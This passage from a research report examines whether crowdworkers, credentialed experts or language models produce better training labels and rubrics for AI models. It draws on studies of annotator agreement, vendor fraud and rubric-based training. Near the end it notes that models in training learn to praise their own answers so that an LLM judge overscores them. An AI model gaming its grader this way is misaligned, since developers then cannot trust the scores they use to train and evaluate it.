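The experts were two members of the research team. They labelled only the 222 examples on which the models' combined answer contradicted the original label, so their examples were harder than average. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.49 before they discussed their differences and 0.85 afterwards. On the same examples, kappa was 0.39 among the four models and zero among the crowdworkers. Comparing 0.49, 0.39 and zero is fairer than comparing 0.07 with 0.70, and it still shows far less agreement among the crowdworkers.

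Nahum and colleagues note that they hired workers with minimal qualifications and that trained crowdworkers might do better. Vendors now screen annotators much more strictly than either study did. The models have changed even more, since GPT-4 and PaLM 2 are several generations old. Both studies still show what happens when a developer hires anonymous workers to read carefully with little training or review.

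### Questions that require specialist knowledge

Someone who lacks the knowledge to recognize an error won't find it by reading carefully. The best-known measurement of the gap between experts and non-experts comes from GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions that David Rein and colleagues published in 2023. They designed the questions so that a web search would not supply the answers. Experts with PhDs scored 65% and skilled non-experts with web access scored 34%, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*.

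Each question has four options, so guessing alone gives 25%. People who know some answers and guess the rest would need to know about 12% of the answers to score 34%, and about 53% to score 65%. One sample question gives the lifetimes of two quantum states and asks which energy difference would let a physicist tell them apart. A non-expert can look up the formula that links lifetime to energy, but first has to realise that it is needed.

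The gap between experts and non-experts on GPQA is wide partly because the questions were chosen to be hard for non-experts. Researchers usually report models' scores on a subset called GPQA Diamond, which Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) describes as 198 questions that the expert checkers answered correctly and at most one of three non-experts did. Non-experts could not have averaged above 33% on that subset, so their 34% score must come from a larger set of questions. GPQA shows how far non-experts can fall behind on questions selected this way, but not how often ordinary questions in medicine or law are as hard for them.

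Models have since passed both groups. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, scores 31% on the Diamond questions in Vals AI's results. By September 2026, the best score in those results was 95.45%, from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and Vals AI had stopped testing new models on the benchmark. Artificial Analysis reports 96.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI's *rip classic benchmarks* calls GPQA "clearly saturated", meaning it no longer separates strong models.

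In 2023 an expert's answer to these questions was far more reliable than the model's, but the model's is now more reliable, which changes what a human judge can contribute. Suppose a model is right on 95 of 100 such questions. A generalist who would score 34% answers each question alone and rejects the model's answer whenever the two differ. If their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, the generalist rejects about four of the model's five wrong answers, but also 63 correct ones. An expert who scores 65% also rejects about four of the wrong answers, along with 33 correct ones.

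Answering a question is also different from judging an answer. An annotator usually sees the model's reasoning, which may make a mistake easier to find or a wrong conclusion more convincing. GPQA did not measure which effect is more common.

### Where crowds match an expert

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) studied comments on the TikTok accounts of six German political parties. Annotators had to decide which comments were hostile to immigrants rather than critical of immigration policy. The researchers recruited eight proficient German speakers through Prolific and kept the six who passed a qualifying test of 50 comments.

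In an early trial, annotators answered one broad question about each comment, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was only 0.175. The researchers then split the question in two. Annotators first decided whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and, if it did, whether it portrayed immigrants negatively, for instance through stereotypes or by blaming them for social problems. Agreement rose to 0.49 in the next pilot and was 0.43 in the main round, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which uses the same scale as kappa.

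An expert then labelled 120 of the comments without seeing the crowd's answers. The expert matched the majority on 88.3% of them, with a kappa of 0.73, and on 96.3% of those where the crowd was unanimous. Kappa averaged 0.65 between the expert and individual annotators, and 0.47 between pairs of annotators. In this task, the annotators' mistakes varied enough for voting to remove many of them.

The evidence comes from a single expert, and another might have drawn the line between hostility and criticism differently. The six annotators had also been tested and given clear instructions, unlike the 377 people in Wu and Aji's experiment. Hakimi and colleagues still paid them only about £9 an hour, or roughly eight cents a label.

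### What makes a task need an expert

The crowdworkers did well on the TikTok comments because everything they had to judge was on the screen. They needed fluent German and some familiarity with German politics, which many people have. Whether a generalist can spot a fault in an answer to the bicarbonate question depends on the fault.

| Fault in the answer | What it takes to notice it | Who can notice it |
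|---|---|---|
| It works out 40 × 65 × 0.3 as 870 | Redoing the multiplication | Any careful reader |
| It gives the normal pH of blood as 7.2 | Looking up one figure | Any careful reader with web access |
| It recommends the full 780 mEq | Knowing that physicians first correct only part of the deficit | A physician, or a careful reader with a physician's rubric |
| It gives the dose only after five paragraphs | A sense of what readers find useful | The people for whom the model is writing |

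Non-experts who look closely can see errors such as a contradiction, a wrong sum or an ignored instruction. Omissions are much harder to spot because an answer that never mentions the danger of overcorrection, for example, contains no false sentence to raise suspicion. Fluent writing also hides errors. The Mechanical Turk workers rated long answers with several major errors at 1025 and short correct answers at 970, while the experts rated the same long answers at 892 and the short correct ones at 1029.

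Searching works well when an annotator needs a single fact, such as the normal pH of blood, but badly when they don't know what to search for or can't tell which of several pages applies to the patient in the question. An annotator who looks up the bicarbonate formula will find that it does give 780 mEq, and may become more confident in the wrong answer.

With a physician's rubric, a generalist could check the dose in an answer by comparing the two texts, which fits Greenblatt's argument that most labelling takes only decent judgment. But the untrained workers hired by Nahum and colleagues hardly agreed at all when they had to compare a text with a source. Greenblatt's division of labour therefore needs generalists who read carefully, or a model to do the comparing.

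Whether non-experts can judge an answer depends on whether the question is one of taste or fact. If a developer wants to know which of two friendly replies people prefer, the majority's preference is the answer. A specialist's vote then counts no more than anyone else's, unless the intended readers are specialists too. A surgeon, for example, knows better than a crowd what surgeons want from an operation summary. But if the question is whether a dose is safe, the number of people who prefer an answer is no evidence that it is right.

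Professional answers often raise all of these issues at once. A developer could ask generalists about the tone of a medical answer and physicians about the dose. Asking generalists about each aspect separately isn't enough. Wu and Aji had crowdworkers rate accuracy, helpfulness and language this way, and the accuracy ratings of 963 and 955 come from that test.

Foody's claim that generalists can't judge strong models' work is therefore right for faults like the full dose, which don't show in the answer and are hard to look up. But the claim is too broad, because generalists can judge whether an answer ignores the user's instructions or takes the wrong tone. These studies didn't measure how common each kind of fault is in the answers that developers pay people to grade, so the share of work that needs an expert is unknown.

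### Generalist work that models now do

Generalists are losing work because developers can hire specialists for answers that are too technical for a generalist, and models can increasingly do the tasks a generalist could handle for less money.

In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) measured how well models do the simpler work. They took one labelling task from each of 14 published political science studies, such as deciding whether a campaign message attacks an opponent or whether a speech treats climate change as a security threat. Thirteen language models and the three researchers, all PhD students, labelled 100 texts for each task using the same written rules. The researchers also recruited 165 crowdworkers, who each labelled 20 of the texts for one task.

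On the 20-text samples, the models' agreement with the PhD students averaged 0.329 by Krippendorff's alpha, compared with 0.199 for the crowdworkers. The models agreed with the students more than the crowdworkers did in 11 of the 14 tasks. Both averages are low partly because half of the texts in each sample were those on which the models disagreed most. In the seven tasks where the students agreed with one another most, their agreement across all 100 texts was 0.61, and every model but the oldest agreed with them at between 0.47 and 0.64. Several of these models are small enough to run on a single computer.

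The students were not specialists in all 14 subjects, so Nakamura and colleagues also recruited five political scientists with relevant doctorates to label the samples for two of the tasks. The table shows the share of identical labels.

| Pair compared | Texts on which models mostly agreed | Texts on which models were most divided |
|---|---|---|
| Expert and expert | 93% | 60% |
| Expert and language model | 90% | 56% |
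| Expert and PhD student | 90% | 56% |
| Expert and crowdworker | 68% | 66% |

On the clear texts, a model could stand in for an expert almost as well as another expert could, and crowdworkers did much worse. Each column covers only 20 texts, and the researchers chose the clear ones by how much the models agreed, which gives the models some advantage. They also compared models and crowdworkers with people whose own labels are open to question. Even so, developers have little reason to pay untrained crowdworkers for work like this.

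Expertise was of limited help on the divided texts. The experts' labels matched 60% of the time, and coin tosses would match half the time because there are only two possible labels. The crowdworkers matched 66% of the time, but with so few texts the difference may be chance. Many of these disagreements came from the instructions. For a task that involved finding discussions of an adversary's domestic politics in Cold War documents, the researchers rewrote the rules with clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases. The students' agreement then rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and the crowdworkers' agreement with one another rose from 0.05 to 0.36. Better instructions can therefore achieve some of what a developer might hope to get by hiring experts.

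Hakimi and colleagues paid $28 for GPT-5.2 to label nearly 26,000 TikTok comments, or about a tenth of a cent each, compared with eight cents for a human label. Nahum and colleagues cite evidence that crowdworkers themselves increasingly use models to help with labelling, and Nakamura and colleagues disabled copying and pasting to prevent this. A developer that doesn't take such precautions may pay human rates for labels produced by a model.

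Models do not yet handle all labelling of this kind well. Nakamura and colleagues describe earlier research as mixed, and note that some models did poorly at following rules for unusual concepts defined by researchers. In the TikTok project, GPT-5.2 produced labels good enough to replace human ones only when it answered the same two questions as the annotators. People still checked the results, because the researchers needed a standard that didn't come from a model.

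### From labels to trained models

All of these comparisons measure answers or labels, but a developer wants a better model. Worse labels don't always produce a worse model, because random mistakes partly cancel out over thousands of labels, though a consistent bias does not.

The crowdworker ratings collected by Wu and Aji show both a weak preference for correct answers and a bias toward long ones. A lead of one Elo point corresponds to about 0.0058 on a reward model's scale. On that scale, short correct answers led short, badly wrong ones by 0.19 in the crowdworkers' ratings of overall quality and by 1.13 in the experts'. With enough comparisons, a reward model trained on the crowdworkers' choices would still learn to rank the correct answer higher. But the crowdworkers also preferred long, badly wrong answers to short correct ones, by 0.32. More of the same labels would only reinforce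 that mistake. Separate instructions about length or more careful annotators might reduce it without the need for specialists.

Two of the research teams trained models on the labels, but only small classifiers, which sort text into categories. Nahum and colleagues improved one by up to 4% by reversing training labels that the language models contradicted with high confidence. Hakimi and colleagues found that classifiers trained on about 25,000 labels from GPT-5.2 outperformed those trained on 3,800 human labels, at roughly a tenth of the cost. Neither team trained separate models on crowdworkers' and specialists' labels for the same items, a comparison a developer would need before deciding whom to hire.

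## Whether a credential predicts a good label

A developer gets a physician's judgment on the bicarbonate question only if five conditions hold. The annotator must really be a physician, know enough about acid–base disorders, do the work personally, spend enough time on it, and be able to turn what they know into a ranking or a rubric. If each condition held for 95% of labels, independently of the others, all five would hold for only 77%. At 90% each, the share would be 59%. A label can be right even when a condition fails, and a competent physician can still make a mistake, but the way these failures add up explains how people with impressive degrees can produce mediocre data.

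### False qualifications and borrowed accounts

The worst reported failure of vetting came in the first year of the shift to experts, in Bulba Experts, a programme Scale AI ran from March 2023 to April 2024 to help train Google's AI. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises an investigation by Inc. magazine, which obtained internal documents and interviewed former contractors. Google's tasks often called for advanced degrees, but a former manager of a task queue said Scale never checked whether contributors had them. The documents describe submissions of gibberish, false information and GPT-generated reasoning. Many of these contributors were still paid, and some whom Scale had removed came back by disguising their location.

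Scale's countermeasures included rejecting or removing contributors from countries including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. This is a poor substitute for checking degrees, because it excludes a qualified physician in Nairobi and admits an unqualified applicant from elsewhere. Scale called Inc.'s story inaccurate and said it had safeguards to remove spam before delivery to customers. Neither Scale nor Inc. said how many bad items got through, so nobody outside Scale and Google can tell whether they harmed Google's models.

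Vendors now check identities, but people have found ways around the checks. According to Forbes' *Mercor's 23-Year-Old Billionaire Founders Grapple With Employee Fraud And North Korean Infiltration* (2026), Mercor employees suspected that North Korean operatives had used stolen credentials to work for the company. Former employees said that the manager of Mercor's Anthropic account had recruited his father and brother as "experts" and sent them hundreds of thousands of dollars in bonuses. Mercor noticed the problem when contractors on several projects received more than it had billed Anthropic. It fired the manager and says it recovered the money.

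Someone other than the owner can also be working on a genuine account. Reporters for AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* posed as account owners and buyers in Facebook and WhatsApp groups that trade accounts on Scale's Outlier platform. Workers in low-paid countries want American or European accounts because they pay higher rates, and the owner takes a share. A Kenyan tasker who said he knew mathematics, chemistry and biology was splitting the earnings of a Canadian account equally with its owner. Another man offered a team for mathematics, physics and chemistry accounts, but complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts.

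The reporters didn't measure how common account trading is. They relied on screenshots and on what traders told them, and when they tried to buy an account for $70, the seller kept raising the price and never handed it over. Outlier told them that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it watches for suspicious behaviour. Some of the people using these accounts may be good at the job, but the degree on the profile belongs to someone else, so it doesn't show whether they are.

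### Annotators who paste in AI output

A real physician working on her own account can still have a chatbot do the task. If the chatbot recommends the full 780 mEq and she doesn't check it, the error enters the training data under her credentials. If several annotators use the same chatbot, their labels will agree, which raises kappa even though the labels are less useful.

The newest figures come from survey research. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (July 2026), a paper about survey respondents who use language models, collects earlier estimates.

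| People or answers studied | What the researchers measured | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Focus-group participants | Suspiciously similar text | about 21% |
| Open-ended answers in crowdsourced surveys since ChatGPT | AI-generated answers | about 30% |
| Online survey participants | Their own admission | 34% |
| Mechanical Turk workers summarising a text | A classifier and logged keystrokes | 33–46% |
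| Survey participants | Copying or pasting of text | up to 45% |

The last figure is an upper limit, since people also copy and paste for other reasons. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), a June survey of researchers who collect text from crowdworkers, 44 out of 100 had noticed responses written by a model. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, which suggests that newer researchers miss some model-written responses. Most of the 44 had judged by an AI-like writing style, which is weak evidence because people barely beat chance at recognising machine-written text in one study cited in *A Penny for Your Prompts*.

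None of these estimates covers credentialed experts. Experts have more to lose if a vendor bans them, but they also do longer writing tasks, where using a model saves more time. Annotators paid a fixed price per task gain much more by finishing early than those paid by the hour, unless the hourly workers report hours they didn't work. Documents from the Bulba programme show that annotators used a model for their work in at least one expert project. They also show that supervisors used ZeroGPT, a tool meant to detect ChatGPT's writing, although some researchers consider such detectors unusable.

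### What a 20-minute AI interview can establish

Mercor relies heavily on the AI interview described earlier, and had used it to evaluate 468,000 people by February 2025, according to Contrary Research. Automation lets Mercor question far more applicants, since human interviewers would have needed 156,000 hours to conduct that many interviews at 20 minutes each. Fortune (2026) reports that the interview is tailored to the applicant's field and that staff then review the application.

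An interview like this can establish that someone can talk about their field and answer follow-up questions on their résumé. A physician asked how to treat severe acidosis would probably mention partial correction. Many impostors would not, though one using a chatbot during the interview might. The interview doesn't prove that a degree is genuine, which requires a check with the university or licensing board. It also can't show who will log in the following week, or how carefully that person will read after dozens of answers in a day.

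Retakes weaken the filter further. Mercor allows three attempts, so if an unqualified applicant has a 20% chance of passing each time and the attempts are independent, the chance of passing at least once is 49%. Mercor also has people look for cheating. A *Fraud QA Analyst* listing, copied by the job board aitrainer.work, offered workers in India $10.50 per task to watch recorded interviews and investigate profiles that software had flagged.

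No one seems to have published a comparison of interview scores with the quality of the same people's later labels. Mercor could make one from its own records, but it would cover only the applicants it accepted, and some of those it rejected might have labeled well.

### Wrong answers from real experts

Genuine experts also make mistakes in their own fields, as they did in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions for testing models. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, built it with Scale AI. Their 2026 *Nature* article, "A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities", describes nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. People with graduate degrees chose submissions in their own fields to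 review, and each question received one to three reviews before a final round of approval.

In 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI tools for science, used human reviewers and AI analysis to check the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam against published research. It judged about 29% of them wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

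Phan, Gatti and colleagues, who organised the exam, replied with lower figures in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025). They put disagreement among experts at 15.4% for the whole exam and about 18% for biology, chemistry and health, or 25% if one dissenting reviewer is enough to count a question as disputed. They also said they had not expected reviewers to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes.

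FutureHouse counted conflicts with the literature, while the organisers counted disagreements between people. Neither figure is exactly an error rate, because the organisers accepted questions based on unpublished research, and a reviewer can reject a correct answer. But even the lowest figure, 15.4%, would mean about 385 disputed questions.

A later review of the whole exam supports FutureHouse. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe it in *HLE-Verified*. The review was done at Alibaba, the Chinese company that develops the Qwen models. Outside specialists judged each question, several models attempted it, and Alibaba's own experts made the final decision. They passed 668 questions unchanged, corrected 1,143 (some only in the written solution) and could not settle the other 689. Among the biology and medicine questions that did not pass unchanged, they judged 38.2% of the answers wrong.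 Across the whole exam, 73% of questions did not pass unchanged. If the share was the same in biology and medicine, about 28% of all answers in those subjects were wrong.

The exam tests Alibaba's models, among others, and the corrections raised the scores of every model that Zhai and colleagues compared, typically by 7 to 10 percentage points. Experts may also be quicker to reject an answer if they know that several strong models rejected it. The models' attempts still helped identify questions that deserved a closer look.

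Reviewers in a hurry probably missed many errors because the questions were so narrow. One question was how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Biologists don't learn the answer in a doctorate, and few could find and check it in five minutes. Having two experts spend two hours each on every question, at $100 an hour, would have cost $1 million, twice the prize money.

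The organisers also concentrated the errors by keeping only questions that the models of the time got wrong, because a model that answers correctly appears to fail when the answer key is wrong. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts to stump the models, and about 13,000 succeeded. If only 3% of the 70,000 had wrong keys, nearly all of those 2,100 would have got through, making up about 16% of the 13,000. Ordinary expert labels may therefore contain far fewer errors than the exam. But developers also want training tasks that their models usually fail, and some of those tasks will look hard only because the expert's answer is wrong.

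It is sometimes debatable whether an answer is wrong. In speculative decoding, one model drafts text and a second model accepts or rejects each piece. One question was what acceptance rate to expect if the same model does both jobs. The contributor answered less than 100%, because chips can round numbers slightly differently in the two steps. Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to exactly 100%, which is correct in theory. An engineer could defend the original answer, and a clearer question would have specified theory or hardware.

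### How often physicians agree

Researchers can study such disagreements at scale with HealthBench, a test of AI health advice that OpenAI built with 262 physicians. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 of these physicians. For each judgment, a physician decided whether a model's answer met one criterion, such as one about emergency referrals. Usually two physicians judged the same case, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

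The physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, so two of them would agree about 65% of the time by chance. Agreement of 77.5% therefore gives a kappa of roughly 0.36. OpenAI reported lower agreement, 55% to 75%, probably because its analysis gave more weight to unmet criteria, which are less common. Agreement between physicians and the model OpenAI used as a grader was in about the same range.

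Physicians may disagree because one of them made a mistake or because the profession is divided. A separate panel of physicians had labelled some of the questions by whether medical knowledge itself was uncertain or the conversation lacked necessary information. These labels help distinguish the two causes of disagreement.

| Type of question | Cases | Share on which physicians split |
|---|---|---|
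| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Genuine medical uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Physicians did not disagree more on questions where medicine has no settled answer, which suggests that professional differences of opinion did not cause most of the splits. One possible reason is that many criteria for such questions concern whether the answer admits the uncertainty, and physicians can agree on that without agreeing on a treatment. Criteria about hedging had the lowest disagreement rate of any group of criteria, 19.2%.

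The 13.2% disagreement on clear questions looks more like error, or different readings of a criterion. If every disagreement there came from one physician's independent mistake, each physician would be wrong on about 7% of judgments. Doctors are also inconsistent with themselves, which differences between schools of thought can't explain. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies with atypia, a borderline abnormality, and repeated their earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

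Missing information doubled the rate of disagreement, perhaps partly because physicians had to mark each criterion as met or not met. Two physicians may both think that a dose is right for most patients but not for those with heart failure, yet give different labels because they imagined different patients. Hiring more senior physicians wouldn't help, but adding the patient's history might. The effect is modest, though, and these categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

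Knowledgeable people also do badly at written explanations. Among the chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam that Zhai and colleagues did not pass unchanged, 67.3% had a valid answer and 70.3% had an invalid written solution, so at least 37.6% had both. Many of the faults were notation errors, but a developer who used the solutions as demonstrations would train a model to repeat them.

It is still unclear whether physicians label cases in their own specialty better. Borgohain and Mariathas found no more agreement when physicians judged such cases, but they had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had received, a method too crude to rule out an effect. They also measured agreement rather than accuracy. Specialists could be more accurate without agreeing more, for example if a cardiologist correctly disagrees with a dermatologist about a heart drug.

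### Selecting annotators by results

A vendor can rely less on degrees by testing people on the work itself, for example by hiding items with known answers among the ordinary ones. The table gives the chance that an annotator passes such a test, with pay calculated at ten minutes per item and $100 an hour.

| Hidden items | Correct answers needed | Annotator who is right 90% of the time | Annotator who is right 80% of the time | Pay for the test items |
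|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17 | 87% | 41% | $333 |
| 50 | 43 | 88% | 19% | $833 |
| 100 | 86 | 93% | 8% | $1,667 |

Twenty test items are enough to catch a spammer but not to separate good annotators from fairly good ones. Fifty do much better and add only 5% to the work of someone who labels 1,000 items, but they would take up half of a project that stops after two days, as Katya's did. The vendor also has to pay experts to establish the answers, and has to replace the items once annotators start sharing them.

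Wrong answer keys are especially harmful here because they penalise the most accurate annotators. If 15% of the keys are wrong, an annotator who is always right will pass the 50-item test only about half the time, while anyone who shares the key-writer's mistake gets credit for it. Hidden items also work better for tasks where annotators choose an answer than for tasks where they write one. A physician's rubric has no single correct text to compare it with, though a vendor could plant a flawed rubric and see whether the physician finds the fault.

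A qualification test before the project costs less, since the vendor pays for it once and can turn people away before they produce anything. The German annotators who judged TikTok comments had passed one, and their majority label usually matched the expert's. The study had no untested group, so it's unknown how much the test contributed. OpenAI's early screening seems less encouraging because the contractors who passed it agreed with one another no more than untested ones did. A vendor also can't learn from a test whether people will stay careful once they have the job.

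Having a second expert review the work catches errors in individual items, including occasional errors by good annotators, but how well it works depends on what the reviewer does. For Humanity's Last Exam, reviewers read a proposed solution for a few minutes and missed many errors. It is safer for the second expert to answer without seeing the first answer. If two physicians each get 7% of yes-or-no judgments wrong, the rate estimated from HealthBench, they will both be wrong only 0.5% of the time. If a third physician decides whenever they differ, the final error rate is about 1.4%, and the developer pays for an average of 2.13 judgments per label. As with any majority vote, these figures hold only if the physicians' errors are independent.

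Vendors can also give more weight to annotators with better records. When errors are independent, the best weight for a yes-or-no vote is ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the annotator's accuracy. Suppose one annotator is right 90% of the time and two others 60%. A simple majority of the three is right 79% of the time, which is worse than the strong annotator alone. The formula gives her a weight of 2.2 and the others 0.4 each, so they can never outvote her and accuracy rises to 90%. The weights are easy to calculate, but the vendor first has to measure each annotator's accuracy.

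Customer approval is a poor measure of how well someone labels. The Mechanical Turk workers who could hardly tell correct answers from badly wrong ones all had near-perfect approval records. Some projects now also pay only for approved work. A listing on the job board of the Concord Monitor, an American newspaper, offered fraud engineers $400 per accepted task. If a task takes three hours, someone with a 90% acceptance rate earns $120 an hour and someone with a 50% rate earns $67, so weaker annotators have a reason to leave. Paying per accepted task shifts the cost of rejected work from the developer to the annotator, but it also gives annotators a reason to let a chatbot write the first draft.

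Among people who are already qualified, selecting by track record may add less than Surge AI and Prolific suggest. In HealthBench, differences in how strictly physicians graded accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in labels, and removing seven outliers' votes reduced disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points. Some physicians may still have been right more often than others, since two equally strict physicians can differ in accuracy. But Borgohain and Mariathas also cite older research in which a physician's performance on one case did not predict performance on the next. In a study of 6,342 medical students, about 80% of the variation in errors arose at the level of the individual question. A good record on heart cases may therefore do little to predict whether a physician will answer a question on acidosis correctly, and a vendor needs many results from each kind of task before it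 can rank its physicians with any confidence.

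## Whether expert input trains better models than cheaper substitutes

A developer could test which source supplies the most useful training data by training copies of one model on data from different sources. Suppose it collects 3,000 medical questions. Physicians write a rubric for each question, generalists with web access write a second set, and a language model writes a third. The developer trains one copy on each set, with the same settings and the same LLM judge. Physicians who wrote none of the rubrics then compare the copies' answers to new questions, without knowing which copy produced which answer.

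The developer would need to make the comparison in two ways, first with the same number of questions for each group and then with the same budget. The first shows whose rubrics improve the model more per question. In the second, the language model can cover far more questions, because a physician's rubric can cost hundreds of dollars, and the extra quantity may make up for lower quality. The developer would also have to train each copy several times, because chance differences between training runs can be as large as the effect it is looking for.

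Published experiments contain parts of this test. Companies that sell human data ran four of the nine discussed here.

### Surge AI's gain without a comparison

In June 2026 Surge AI reported that a small set of expert-written rubrics had greatly improved a small model. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,000 prompts, each with 10 to 40 criteria. Experts wrote the prompts and rubrics and tested each criterion on the LLM judge. They graded a sample answer by hand, checked that the judge agreed, then edited the answer so that the verdict should change and checked again. One criterion prohibited alliteration in a poem, and the judge marked "his heart" as a violation, so the expert rewrote the criterion with a narrower definition of alliteration.

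The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on about 900 of the prompts. On the remaining prompts, the share of criteria it met rose from 57.9% to 73.4%. A Qwen model about 60 times larger met 73.9% without this training. The small model also improved on two benchmarks that Surge had not written, from 28.2% to 36.6% on AdvancedIF and from 41.1% to 51.2% on MultiChallenge. Some of the largest gains were in conversations with several turns, although every training prompt had a single turn. Mehta and colleagues suspect that keeping track of 19 requirements in one prompt takes much the same skill as remembering them over a long conversation.

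This is good evidence that reinforcement learning on careful rubrics works and that the benefit carries over to other tests. It is weak evidence that experts have to write the rubrics, because Surge did not train a second copy of the model on rubrics from generalists or a language model. Business writing and scheduling made up 61% of the prompts, and a capable generalist might write good criteria for an email or a timetable. The figures also come from a single training run. Mehta and colleagues note that their model gained 8.4 points on AdvancedIF, more than the 6.7 points the benchmark's makers gained with AI-written rubrics. But they acknowledge that this comparison is only suggestive, because the two teams started from different models and trained them differently.

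### Human and AI rubrics for the same questions

Scale AI's *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) compared rubrics written by people with rubrics written by OpenAI's o3-mini for the same 1,500 everyday prompts and 1,864 problems in physics, chemistry, biology and mathematics. Experts wrote the human rubrics for the science and mathematics problems. The researchers trained copies of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on each set. In the table, all figures are percentages, and a win rate is how often an AI judge preferred the model's answer to a comparison answer.

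| Test | Before training | AI rubrics | Human rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale's everyday prompts, rubric score | 55.4 | 58.8 | 61.0 |
| Scale's everyday prompts, win rate | 39.0 | 52.8 | 62.2 |
| Scale's science problems, rubric score | 33.6 | 37.1 | 39.2 |
| Scale's science problems, win rate | 31.9 | 46.4 | 51.8 |
| AlpacaEval (general requests), win rate | 30.0 | 39.5 | 46.4 |
| AlpacaEval, win rate adjusted for length | 28.2 | 28.2 | 28.0 |
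| Arena-Hard (harder requests), win rate | 50.0 | 51.5 | 52.4 |
| GPQA Diamond, accuracy | 34.7 | 36.6 | 36.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics), accuracy | 79.2 | 79.2 | 79.9 |

Human rubrics gave better results than AI rubrics on seven of the nine measures, but on Scale's own rubric scores, AI rubrics produced about three-fifths of the gain that human rubrics did. If the same share held for Surge's tasks, which is only a rough guess, AI rubrics would have produced nine or ten points of Surge's 15.5-point gain.

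The advantage is also much smaller outside Scale's own tests. The human rubrics led by 6.9 points on AlpacaEval, but the lead disappears when the score is adjusted for length, so it probably came from longer answers. The AI rubrics led by 0.4 points on GPQA Diamond, which is less than one question. The human rubrics' remaining leads are 0.9 points on Arena-Hard and 0.7 on GSM8K.

Rezaei and colleagues got their best results by combining the two. Someone writing a rubric before training can't anticipate everything the model will do during it. In the paper's example, a rubric for a question about how to test for carbon dioxide rewards any answer that mentions limewater turning milky, so an answer that adds an irrelevant remark about solubility still gets full marks. Models also learn to praise their own answers, for instance by saying that the following advice is the most relevant, which can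 lead an LLM judge to score them too highly.

To catch such habits, o3-mini compared answers from the model in training with answers from an earlier version, and turned the differences into about eight new criteria per prompt. Adding these criteria to the human rubrics improved results on all nine measures. The AlpacaEval win rate rose from 46.4% to 55.0%, and from 28.0% to 30.4% after adjusting for length. A human expert could hardly write these criteria, because they have to be updated as the model changes at every training step. Because the experiment started from human rubrics, it does not show whether o3-mini's criteria could have made up for starting with weaker, AI-written rubrics.

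### Physicians' rubrics against AI rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues, also at Scale AI, made the comparison in medicine. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in several ways on 3,500 HealthBench questions for which physicians had already written rubrics. They tested each version on 1,000 other HealthBench questions, again using the physicians' rubrics.

| What the model learned from | Score |
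|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| An AI judge's score from 1 to 10, without a rubric | 23.9% |
| The same kind of score, with a reference answer for the judge | 31.7% |
| AI rubrics | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubrics | 34.8% |
| AI rubrics written with a reference answer at hand | 35.9% |

Physicians' rubrics scored 2.8 points higher than rubrics AI wrote without a reference answer. When AI had a reference answer, such as the one containing the 150 mEq dose that GPT-4o used for the bicarbonate rubric, its rubrics scored 1.1 points higher than the physicians', but that lead is too small to mean much. In another of Gunjal and colleagues' comparisons, rubrics from the same model with the same kind of reference answers scored 37.2%.

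The best AI-generated rubrics still depended on an expert's answer, which a model could expand into criteria. This might save developers money if physicians can write an answer faster than a rubric.

The expert answers were the least effective material when the model imitated them. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the vendor Handshake's AI business, suggests a reason. It found that HealthBench's human-written answers do not score highly on HealthBench's own physician rubrics. A model that imitates such an answer learns its omissions too, whereas one that writes a rubric from it can take the essential point, such as the safe dose, and add requirements that the physician left out.

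### Why rubric tests favour rubric-trained models

Both Scale AI experiments relied heavily on human-written rubrics for testing as well as training. This favors the model trained on human rubrics, because people who follow the same guidelines tend to ask for the same things.

Suppose a test rubric has ten criteria of equal weight. Six concern the medicine, and four reflect the habits of the rubric's writers, such as advising a follow-up appointment or listing warning signs in every answer. Model A, trained on rubrics from the same writers, meets four of the medical criteria and all four habitual ones, so it scores 80%. Model B, trained on other rubrics, meets five of the medical criteria but only one habitual one, so it scores 60% despite doing better on the medicine.

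The results from Rezaei and colleagues fit this pattern, since the human rubrics' lead was clearest on tests with similar human rubrics. Surge measured its 15.5-point gain on prompts and rubrics written by the same workforce, using the same procedure, as its training data. The gains of 8.4 points on AdvancedIF and 10.1 points on MultiChallenge are more convincing because other people wrote those tests, but both also grade answers with rubrics.

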